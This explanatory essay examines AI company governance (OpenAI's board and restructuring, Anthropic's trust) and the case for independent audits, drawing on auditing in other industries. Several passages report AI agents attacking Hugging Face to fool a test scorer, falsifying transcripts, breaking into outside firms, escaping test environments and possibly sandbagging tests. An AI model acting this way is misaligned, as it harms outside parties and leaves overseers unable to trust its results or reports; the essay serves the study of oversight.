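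OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the old board's removal of Sam Altman. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also criticized the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

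This review is a good example of formal oversight that gives outsiders little to rely on. The investigators had access to people and records that no journalist could have reached, but the company whose leadership was in dispute released only their conclusions. Readers cannot check whether the evidence supports Toner's account of the safety processes.

The board might have won if it had documented its reasons, told Microsoft earlier and chosen a successor whom the staff trusted. But it would still have needed most of the employees to stay, which no charter can guarantee.

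### The conditions set by two attorneys general

The dismissal also turned investors against the nonprofit's control. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* describes a May 2025 letter in which OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its unusual governance. The lawyers may have overstated the problem, since Bloomberg had reported that one of the company's funding rounds was oversubscribed. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had invested $30 billion with a right to take back $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure.

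OpenAI first proposed to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. It had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from both offices, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

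In October 2025, the two states agreed not to object, on several conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.

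OpenAI's safety committee can delay a single model, which gives directors a more usable power than the old board had. In 2023 the board could dismiss the chief executive, but doing so put the whole company at risk. Staff are much less likely to resign over a delay. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, counted the committee's authority and the mission-only rule as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

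The agreement leaves the company a good deal of influence over the people who oversee it:

- Only two of the Foundation's directors, one of them Kolter, must stay off the company's board. The rest can sit on both and oversee themselves.
- The company's board decides which of its own members count as independent.
- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duty to the mission, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.
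- The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. SoftBank's finance chief had said of the revised plan in May that "nothing has really changed". If a committee never overrules management, it may be weak, or management may be fixing problems before the committee has to act. OpenAI has since held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Outsiders cannot tell from the delay whether the committee demanded it.

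The attorneys general are outsiders with legal power, and the California agreement gives Rob Bonta's office some ways to monitor OpenAI. Senior company staff must be available to meet with the office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and it pays for any experts the office hires to review the change. A San Francisco court settles disputes.

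These arrangements did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. On November 16 Bonta sued the Foundation and the company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that the complaint alleges about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and that OpenAI had told Bonta's office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has ruled on the allegations.

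The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies without a nonprofit parent. The Safety and Security Committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but these incidents happened during testing. It also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded tighter controls earlier. It is not publicly known whether the committee tried to.

### Who reviews a model inside OpenAI

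Most safety decisions never reach a board. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version from December 2023, welcomed the board's right to overrule management because it gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive. It objected that the advisers had no veto, so leaders could overrule a recommendation to stop as easily as one to go ahead. It proposed that each group in the process should be able to block a risky step by itself.

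The people in these roles have changed often. When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its members included Altman and several managers whose work the committee was supposed to review. Altman left the committee that September. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the second head of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, had moved to another job less than a year after replacing the first. The Safety Advisory Group had a named chair, Sandhini Agarwal, but the framework did not identify the group's other members. A former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised", even from inside the company.

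In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's subjects among senior staff elsewhere, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot judge how well a safety team works if they cannot establish whether it exists.

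OpenAI's safety reviews cover three stages in a model's development. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sealed environments with no live internet access, and other strong models try to break out so that engineers can find weaknesses in the containment. Employees then use the model for practical work before it is released to the public. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring at first, when it knows least about how the model behaves. As the model gains access to more systems, its own tendencies and the controls built around it matter more.

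OpenAI wants each review to rest on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, covers technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI companies will struggle to match the rigor of aviation and nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

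A written argument is easier to criticize than an unexplained decision, and an auditor could examine it later. For now, OpenAI writes the argument, judges it and decides what to do if it fails. Employees who disagree can appeal only to higher levels of OpenAI. The three safety researchers dismissed in October addressed their open letter to the board, its safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others, and the company's research leaders gave the public reply.

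### Anthropic's trust after the share listing

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, but did not consider that enough. It wrote that the status allows directors to put the public ahead of profit but does not make them answerable to anyone except shareholders. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee.

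The trust was entitled to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant in the weeks before the company sold shares to the public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The chief executive broke ties, so until the trust filled its seat, the shareholders' directors could win any vote that split along those lines.

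Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with regulators before the sale, divides control among three main groups. The trust holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Ordinary shareholders, including the public, hold the remaining 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

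An investor who wants faster releases therefore cannot take over the company by buying its shares. This protects the trust from one kind of pressure, but it benefits the founders more than the trustees. The trust's share makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it is exempt from having an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members at the time of the filing, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold seats elected by the trust.

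NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees have no disclosed power to dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, and those directors would face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's staff own shares too, and the share price would react to the dismissal within minutes.

Shareholders may also be able to weaken the trust. Anthropic said when it introduced the trust in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The agreement that governs the trust was still not public in early October 2026, so outsiders did not know how large that supermajority had to be.

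### What inside bodies offer, and to whom

Internal bodies can act quickly. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1. By contrast, California's lawsuit came four months after the attack that prompted it. Directors can also, in principle, see nearly everything without negotiating a confidentiality agreement. They have legal duties too. An OpenAI director who sacrificed safety for profit would break the company's charter, while an outside evaluator whose warning is ignored can usually only publish it.

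The public can do little to enforce those duties. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and at a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital that relies on an AI safeguard has no such right. The attorneys general gained influence over OpenAI because they supervise the charity that controls it, but no charity controls Anthropic.

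Outsiders also need to know what an overseer examined, what standard it applied and whether anyone disagreed. When a company releases a model, they can infer that nobody stopped the release, but they can't tell whether the directors spent a week on the evidence, read a two-page summary or never met.

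## The argument for outside audits, and the objections to it

An outside auditor could tell the public what it examined, what standard it applied and what it concluded. The case for letting one into an AI developer rests on five premises:

1. Developers know more about the risks of their models than the people exposed to those risks.
2. Developers gain by making their models look safer than they are.
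3. Publishing more cannot close the gap, because some of the evidence must stay secret.
4. A competent outsider with access would catch failures that the developer misses or hides.
5. The outsider's findings would change what the developer does.

A critic can accept that developers should not vouch for themselves and still doubt that auditors would do better, so these two claims need separate defenses.

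### What developers know and what they gain

The attack on Hugging Face counts against the claim that developers know more than outside auditors. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, 2026. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attackers had reached its data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found evidence against its own agents only on July 20, about a week after the attack peaked. Anthropic took longer. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) recounts that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier.

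The premise holds if it is about access to evidence. OpenAI could work out which models took part and what they had been trying to do because it had their transcripts, while Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems. A developer that has never looked through its records is also worth auditing, since it cannot warn anyone about a failure it hasn't noticed.

Another objection to the claim that developers gain from overstating safety is that accidents drive away customers and bring lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic also both admitted to embarrassing failures. Freedman and Hadfield, who want the government to license auditors, give them credit for this but argue that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Their argument goes too far in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, but it fits Anthropic's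 three break-ins better. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody outside the companies can say what share of all such incidents these are.

A reputation for honesty is profitable only if customers can tell honest developers from the rest. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection, in which a careful developer pays for safety work while a careless one spends less and makes the same claims. If buyers can't see the difference, the careful developer loses out, so it would gain from a credible audit. Similarly, the leaders of the early American aviation industry supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought air travel could not reach its commercial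 potential without them.

### Whether publishing more would be enough

Companies can use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and thousands of readers might find more mistakes than one auditor. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article in the Financial Express, accepts that publishing a model's exact weaknesses could do real damage, but argues that this justifies withholding only carefully limited details. Developers' scores on the White House commitments showed that they could publish more than they do.

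Some details of safeguards have to stay secret even if a developer has nothing to be embarrassed about. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time. Some dangerous systems run only inside the company or go to selected customers, so tests of the public product miss them. Systems made of many interacting models are hard to understand from their final output. More capable models may also deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on a test, and an outsider who sees only the answers is unlikely to notice.

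An outsider with access to unpublished material can also judge whether a developer is justified in withholding it, which someone with only the public version cannot do. METR (2025) read both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance.

### Whether an outsider would find anything

Critics have a good deal of evidence on the limits of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to many agents working together.

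A dishonest developer could make audits harder. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed what they call the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test. The AI model itself may also tamper with the evidence. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. METR also had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

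Outside testing can itself cause incidents. OpenAI disclosed that on August 3, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute told it about a routine cybersecurity evaluation in which models from OpenAI and another lab went beyond the scope of the test. This is a reason for outside testers to contain models carefully, but it doesn't justify leaving testing to developers, since the Hugging Face attack began in a developer's own evaluation.

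The best reply to the critics is that an auditor can check whether a company's argument is sound instead of predicting how a model will behave. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with the help of non-public material and was able to conclude, without knowing how high the risk was, that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it.

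Outsiders have also found technical faults. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers first dismissed some flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, as "useless" to an attacker. Outside researchers then combined these flaws with a known technique and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer for a cybersecurity test worked, so that they could fool it. Many news accounts had wrongly said the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but METR found that they had already worked out how to produce answers. A developer that believed the news accounts might have hidden the answers better and left the agents' motive to fool the scorer in place.

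These cases show that outsiders catch some failures, but not what proportion, and the value of an audit depends heavily on that proportion.

### Whether a finding would change anything

A developer can undergo an audit and change nothing. There is evidence that developers do respond, but it comes from easy cases. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements because of the center's work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's side of the arrangement, which began with a voluntary agreement. Anthropic revised its first sabotage report several times while METR was reviewing it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the outside investigation informed the company's own analysis.

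All of these accounts come from people who took part and had reason to describe the work as useful. The companies had also volunteered, so they were probably more willing than most to act on what they heard. And fixing a security flaw costs far less than delaying a release. In Gujarat, India, factories polluted less after an experiment gave their auditors incentives to report honestly, but a regulator could punish those factories. An AI developer that rejects a voluntary evaluator's advice risks mainly bad publicity.

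### How much a clean report is worth

Suppose a safeguard, such as a filter on dangerous biology requests, has a 20% chance of being defective. If every developer promises that its safeguard works, whether or not it does, anyone who hears the promise should still think the chance of a defect is 20%.

Now an auditor examines all 1,000. It detects 70% of defects, so it faults 140 of the defective safeguards and passes the other 60. It wrongly faults 5% of the sound ones, which is 40, and passes 760. It has therefore issued 820 clean reports, and 60 of those safeguards are defective:

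60 ÷ 820 = 7.3%

Suppose instead that the auditor withholds half its adverse findings and issues clean reports in their place. It has 180 adverse findings, 140 correct and 40 mistaken. It drops 70 of the correct ones and 20 of the mistaken ones. The clean reports now cover 130 defective safeguards and 780 sound ones:

130 ÷ 910 = 14.3%

| What an outsider has | Defective | Sound | Chance of a defect |
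|---|---|---|---|
| A promise | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| A clean report from an auditor that reports everything | 60 | 760 | 7.3% |
| A clean report from an auditor that withholds half its adverse findings | 130 | 780 | 14.3% |
| A clean report from an honest auditor that detects only 20% of defects | 160 | 760 | 17.4% |

The last row shows that honesty cannot make up for poor access or lack of skill. An honest auditor that misses most defects tells outsiders less than a skilled one that suppresses half of what it finds. An auditor that suppressed everything would bring the figure back to 20%.

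The calculation assumes that readers know how the auditor behaves. If they think the auditor reports everything, they will believe the risk is 7% when it is 14%, and may rely on a safeguard they would otherwise have treated with caution.

An auditor might also withhold a finding by publishing nothing. A clean report would then be as strong evidence as before, and 70 of the 90 safeguards without a report would be defective. Readers could learn a lot from a missing report, but only if they knew an audit had taken place. METR agreed to let companies leave its 2026 study without public notice, so readers could not tell whether a company missing from the study had taken part.

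An audit reduces the number of defective safeguards only if developers fix the defects it finds. Of the 1,000 safeguards, 200 are defective, and 60 would remain so if developers fixed every defect the honest auditor finds. Developers also need a chance to respond, because 40 of the auditor's 180 adverse findings are wrong.

### Whether scrutiny drives out candor

Auditors depend on what people inside the company tell them, and formal scrutiny could make those people say less. An engineer might not write an email about a possible flaw if an auditor may read it. A company that expects a penalty might answer only the questions it has to. California's lawsuit against OpenAI refers to losses of control that the company itself had reported to the attorney general's office. Lawyers at other developers could conclude that reporting less is safer.

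Informal arrangements do not guarantee candor either. After the dismissals at OpenAI, which involved no licensed auditor, Jasmine Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next", according to KJZZ. OpenAI denies this.

Management researchers and economists have studied a similar question about business contracts. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, notes that firms often rely on contracts and trust together, and that scholars disagree about how each affects the other.

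Some argue that formal contracts crowd out trust. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes an experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan using the example of two rival companies that agree to avoid a cheap but polluting process. If the companies rely on each other's word and both keep it, their chief executives come to trust each other, but if they sign a binding contract, each assumes the other behaves well only because of it.

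The same could happen with audits. If every developer must pass one, outsiders who see a safe release can't tell whether the company is careful or merely complying. Someone deciding whether to use a safeguard may not care, as long as it works. The company's motives matter more in situations that the auditor's criteria don't cover, and a fast-moving technology will produce many of those.

Studies of real businesses tend to find contracts and trust together. Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do formal contracts and relational governance function as substitutes or complements?*, surveyed managers who bought information services. Those with more customized contracts also had closer working relationships, and having both was associated with better results. Contracts made expectations clear, and trust covered what they left out. But the survey can't show that contracts created the trust, because good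 managers may do both.

An experiment can separate the two. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, set up laboratory markets in which seven employers hired from a pool of ten workers over 15 rounds. Employers promised a wage and asked for a level of effort, but workers could choose how hard to work after accepting. To vary trust, the researchers first showed employers real choices by earlier workers, either mostly trustworthy or mostly untrustworthy. They also varied how far the market's rules supported agreements:

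| Rules | Effect of greater trust |
|---|---|
| Employers can break wage promises, and nobody can recognize a past partner | None; wages and effort stay low |
| Wage promises are binding | Wages and effort rise at first, then wages fall back as employers learn that generosity does not pay |
| Wage promises are binding, and employers can see each worker's past performance | Large and lasting gains |

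Better rules achieved little when employers distrusted workers. Those employers paid low wages from the start, so they never learned which workers would have reciprocated a high wage. In the high-trust markets with the strongest rules, employers paid well, kept track of which workers reciprocated, and stopped rewarding those who did not.

An audit supplies something like the record of past performance in the third row. If the comparison holds, audits would do the most good where customers and governments are ready to reward developers that have good records, and less where they assume all developers are equally bad. In the experiment, cooperation weakened toward the final round, when a good reputation was about to lose its value. The same may happen among AI developers who expect the race to end within a few years.

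Bartling and colleagues also tested even stronger enforcement and found that it could replace trust. Nobody can yet enforce AI safety that tightly, so audits have to work alongside trust. The practical problem is designing audits so that people keep talking.

### How aviation protects frank reports

American aviation has had a formal way of handling this problem for 50 years. In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later. The system for passing on warnings failed, though accounts differ on how. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* records that United shared the warning only within the company. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that United told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information.

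The FAA created a reporting program in 1975, and NASA has run it since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA describes the system as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. The FAA pays for most of the work, but NASA does not regulate pilots, so they can report a mistake without telling the people who could suspend their licenses. NASA pays for the program's director itself, which NASA (2016) says helps protect the program's independence.

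When a pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, two analysts screen it within five working days, and one may call the sender with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the sender, returns the part of the form with the sender's name on it as proof of filing, and destroys the original. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert without names to whoever can fix it.

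The FAA may still find that the person who filed the report broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

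The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts. Some of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one.

NASA cannot order anyone to correct a hazard. The reports are also a poor measure of how often problems occur, because people choose whether to send them, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with statistics based on them. Even so, the program shows that a formal system can encourage frankness, partly because the FAA can waive penalties in exchange for reports. A regulator without the power to punish pilots could not offer this incentive.

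A confidential incident reporting system for AI, like the one in aviation, would face problems that aviation does not. The United States has many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a report about an unusual incident could identify the company, and perhaps the employee, even without names. A waiver of government penalties would not stop a company from firing an employee who filed a report. A confidential system would probably work best for near misses and small failures that several companies share. Major incidents would still need a separate investigation. The FAA's waiver similarly excludes accidents.

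### What an audit needs to be worth more than a promise

A useful audit has to be independent. An auditor that fears losing its fee or its next invitation has a reason to soften adverse findings, so fewer of them may reach the public.

An auditor's access and skill determine how many defects it finds. METR initially planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI invited METR back twice, the second time to provide a fuller set of transcripts after METR had pointed out gaps in the data. METR believes the broader data greatly strengthened its report, but it had no right to demand that data.

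The example also assumes that everyone agrees on what "defective" means. If the developer and auditor have not agreed on criteria beforehand, the developer can accept all of the auditor's facts and still reject the conclusion.

Whether audits reduce the number of defective safeguards depends on the consequences of a failed audit. These could include a blocked release, a lost contract or a higher insurance premium, as long as the developer doesn't decide alone whether to accept them.

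Readers of an audit report need a check on the auditor, because a clean report can look the same whether the auditor detects 70% of defects or 20%. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could re-examine a sample of finished audits, or give auditors safeguards with known defects and count how many of the defects they find.

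## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor is independent in fact if its conclusions do not depend on what it stands to gain or lose from them. It is independent in appearance if an informed outsider has no good reason to suspect that they do. An auditor might own shares in a developer and still report every flaw it finds, or own none and go easy on the developer to win its next contract. Outsiders cannot see motives, so rules on independence mostly deal with facts that affect appearance, such as who owns shares, who pays whom and who used to work where.

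In the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses its auditor and pays the fee. Most auditing works this way. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

### How the auditee-pays model bends findings

A company's freedom to choose can distort the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer has a borderline safeguard, and each of five honest auditors has a 30% chance of passing it. A developer that hires one of them at random gets a clean report 30% of the time. If it can sound out all five first, it misses a clean report only when all five would fail the safeguard, which happens 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time. Its chance of a clean report is now 83%, and nobody has lied. (If the auditors tend to share the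 same doubts, shopping around helps less.)

When AI developers can choose their own auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency get more work over time. They can also undercut stricter rivals on price, because an audit costs less if the auditor skips the measurements.

Repeat business adds to the pressure. An auditor risks every future fee from a client by writing a harsh report, but loses nothing by writing a soft one unless someone discovers the flaw. Both sides understand this, so the client does not have to make a threat.

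Many auditors also sell their clients other services, such as consulting. The client can then reward or punish the auditor without changing the audit contract, and the auditor may examine systems that its own consultants helped design.

An individual evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if her current employer takes none of its money. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to regulators who move to companies they once oversaw. They also point out that evaluators who come from AI companies may still own shares they cannot yet sell.

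### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

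The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the ordinary system. For the rest, Duflo and colleagues and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits known as back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
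- In the second year, the pool paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the ordinary plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare both systems with independent measurements. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

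| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles. The back-checks put the figure at 59%.

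Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at plants where the pool paid them than at plants that had hired them, so they evidently knew how to measure it. Better incentives removed most of the false reports in Gujarat, but not all, which bears on the argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

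The plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants with ordinary audits about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power over 70% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was under one and a half times the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants with ordinary audits heavily influence it. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate by roughly a third to a half.

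The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that some would fail alone. Auditors could take higher pay without doing more work if nobody checked them, and back-checks would do less good if plants could still pick a lenient auditor. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The trial also lasted only two years, and with more time auditors might have found ways to collude with the people checking them.

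### Inspections of factories that supply global brands

The Gujarat trial simultaneously changed who chose the auditor and who paid it. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides evidence on payment alone, from 16,795 inspections of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the inspections between 2004 and 2009 for brands that wanted to know whether their suppliers used child labor, blocked fire exits or underpaid workers.

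Inspections found an average of 6.5 violations. Across inspections of the same factory, inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before.

These effects are far smaller than the one in Gujarat, probably because the brands nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay, so a factory had little chance to pick a lenient inspector. If so, letting a company choose its auditor does more damage than having it pay the fee. The two settings differ too much to be sure, and nobody back-checked the factory inspections, so the study cannot show how many violations the inspectors missed under either arrangement. Inspectors can miss a lot, as in 2012, when auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some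 of them trapped behind locked emergency exits.

Both money and training had an influence. Teams with better-trained inspectors reported more violations. Short and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or had lucrative chances to sell other services.

### Credit ratings before 2008, and Enron

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Brundage and colleagues cite the years before the 2008 financial crisis as an example of the "rubber stamping" that happens when assessors compete for the business of those they assess.

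Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of rating agencies. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell to investors in slices. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore seems to have had staff who could see the problem. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged the companies had more business at stake.

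Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting ($27 million) than for auditing ($25 million). Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with revenue of about $9 billion, so it could have survived losing Enron as a client. But the partners who handled the account had much more to lose than the firm did, and Brundage and colleagues note that Andersen's internal incentives favored keeping clients satisfied. A large auditor can therefore lack independence even when each client provides only a small share of its income.

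In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but this did not become law. American companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

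### What carries over to AI

AI developers can shop for lenient evaluators, as Gujarat's factories could, and they are also the most obvious future employers of skilled evaluators. But the market for AI evaluation is much smaller than Gujarat's audit market, where 34 to 42 firms worked on several hundred plants each year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI, with about 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and 21 to 50 at METR. An evaluator that offends one developer may lose much of its work, and other developers will hear about it.

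One advantage of a small market is that everyone would also hear about an evaluator that covered up a danger. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in concentrated markets, but say recent American history shows that it is not enough without a regulator. Andersen approved misleading accounts despite having one of the best-known names in accounting.

Two other differences make the Gujarat reforms harder to copy. An engineering college could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but a developer's safety argument contains no measurement to repeat. Such back-checks would work better for narrow claims, such as how many attacks a filter blocks. A plant in Gujarat that refused an audit could also lose its water and electricity, whereas an AI developer can usually turn an evaluator away.

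### Who pays AI evaluators now

METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It can do without that money because it has donors, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* records that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gave METR free computing credits to support its research. The free use it accepted for the Hugging Face investigation, worth about $400,000, was less than 1% of the sum it had just raised. It would also be odd for an evaluator to pay a developer to test its models. Credits are a bigger concern if an evaluator comes to need them for its other research, because the developer could then disrupt that research by withdrawing them.

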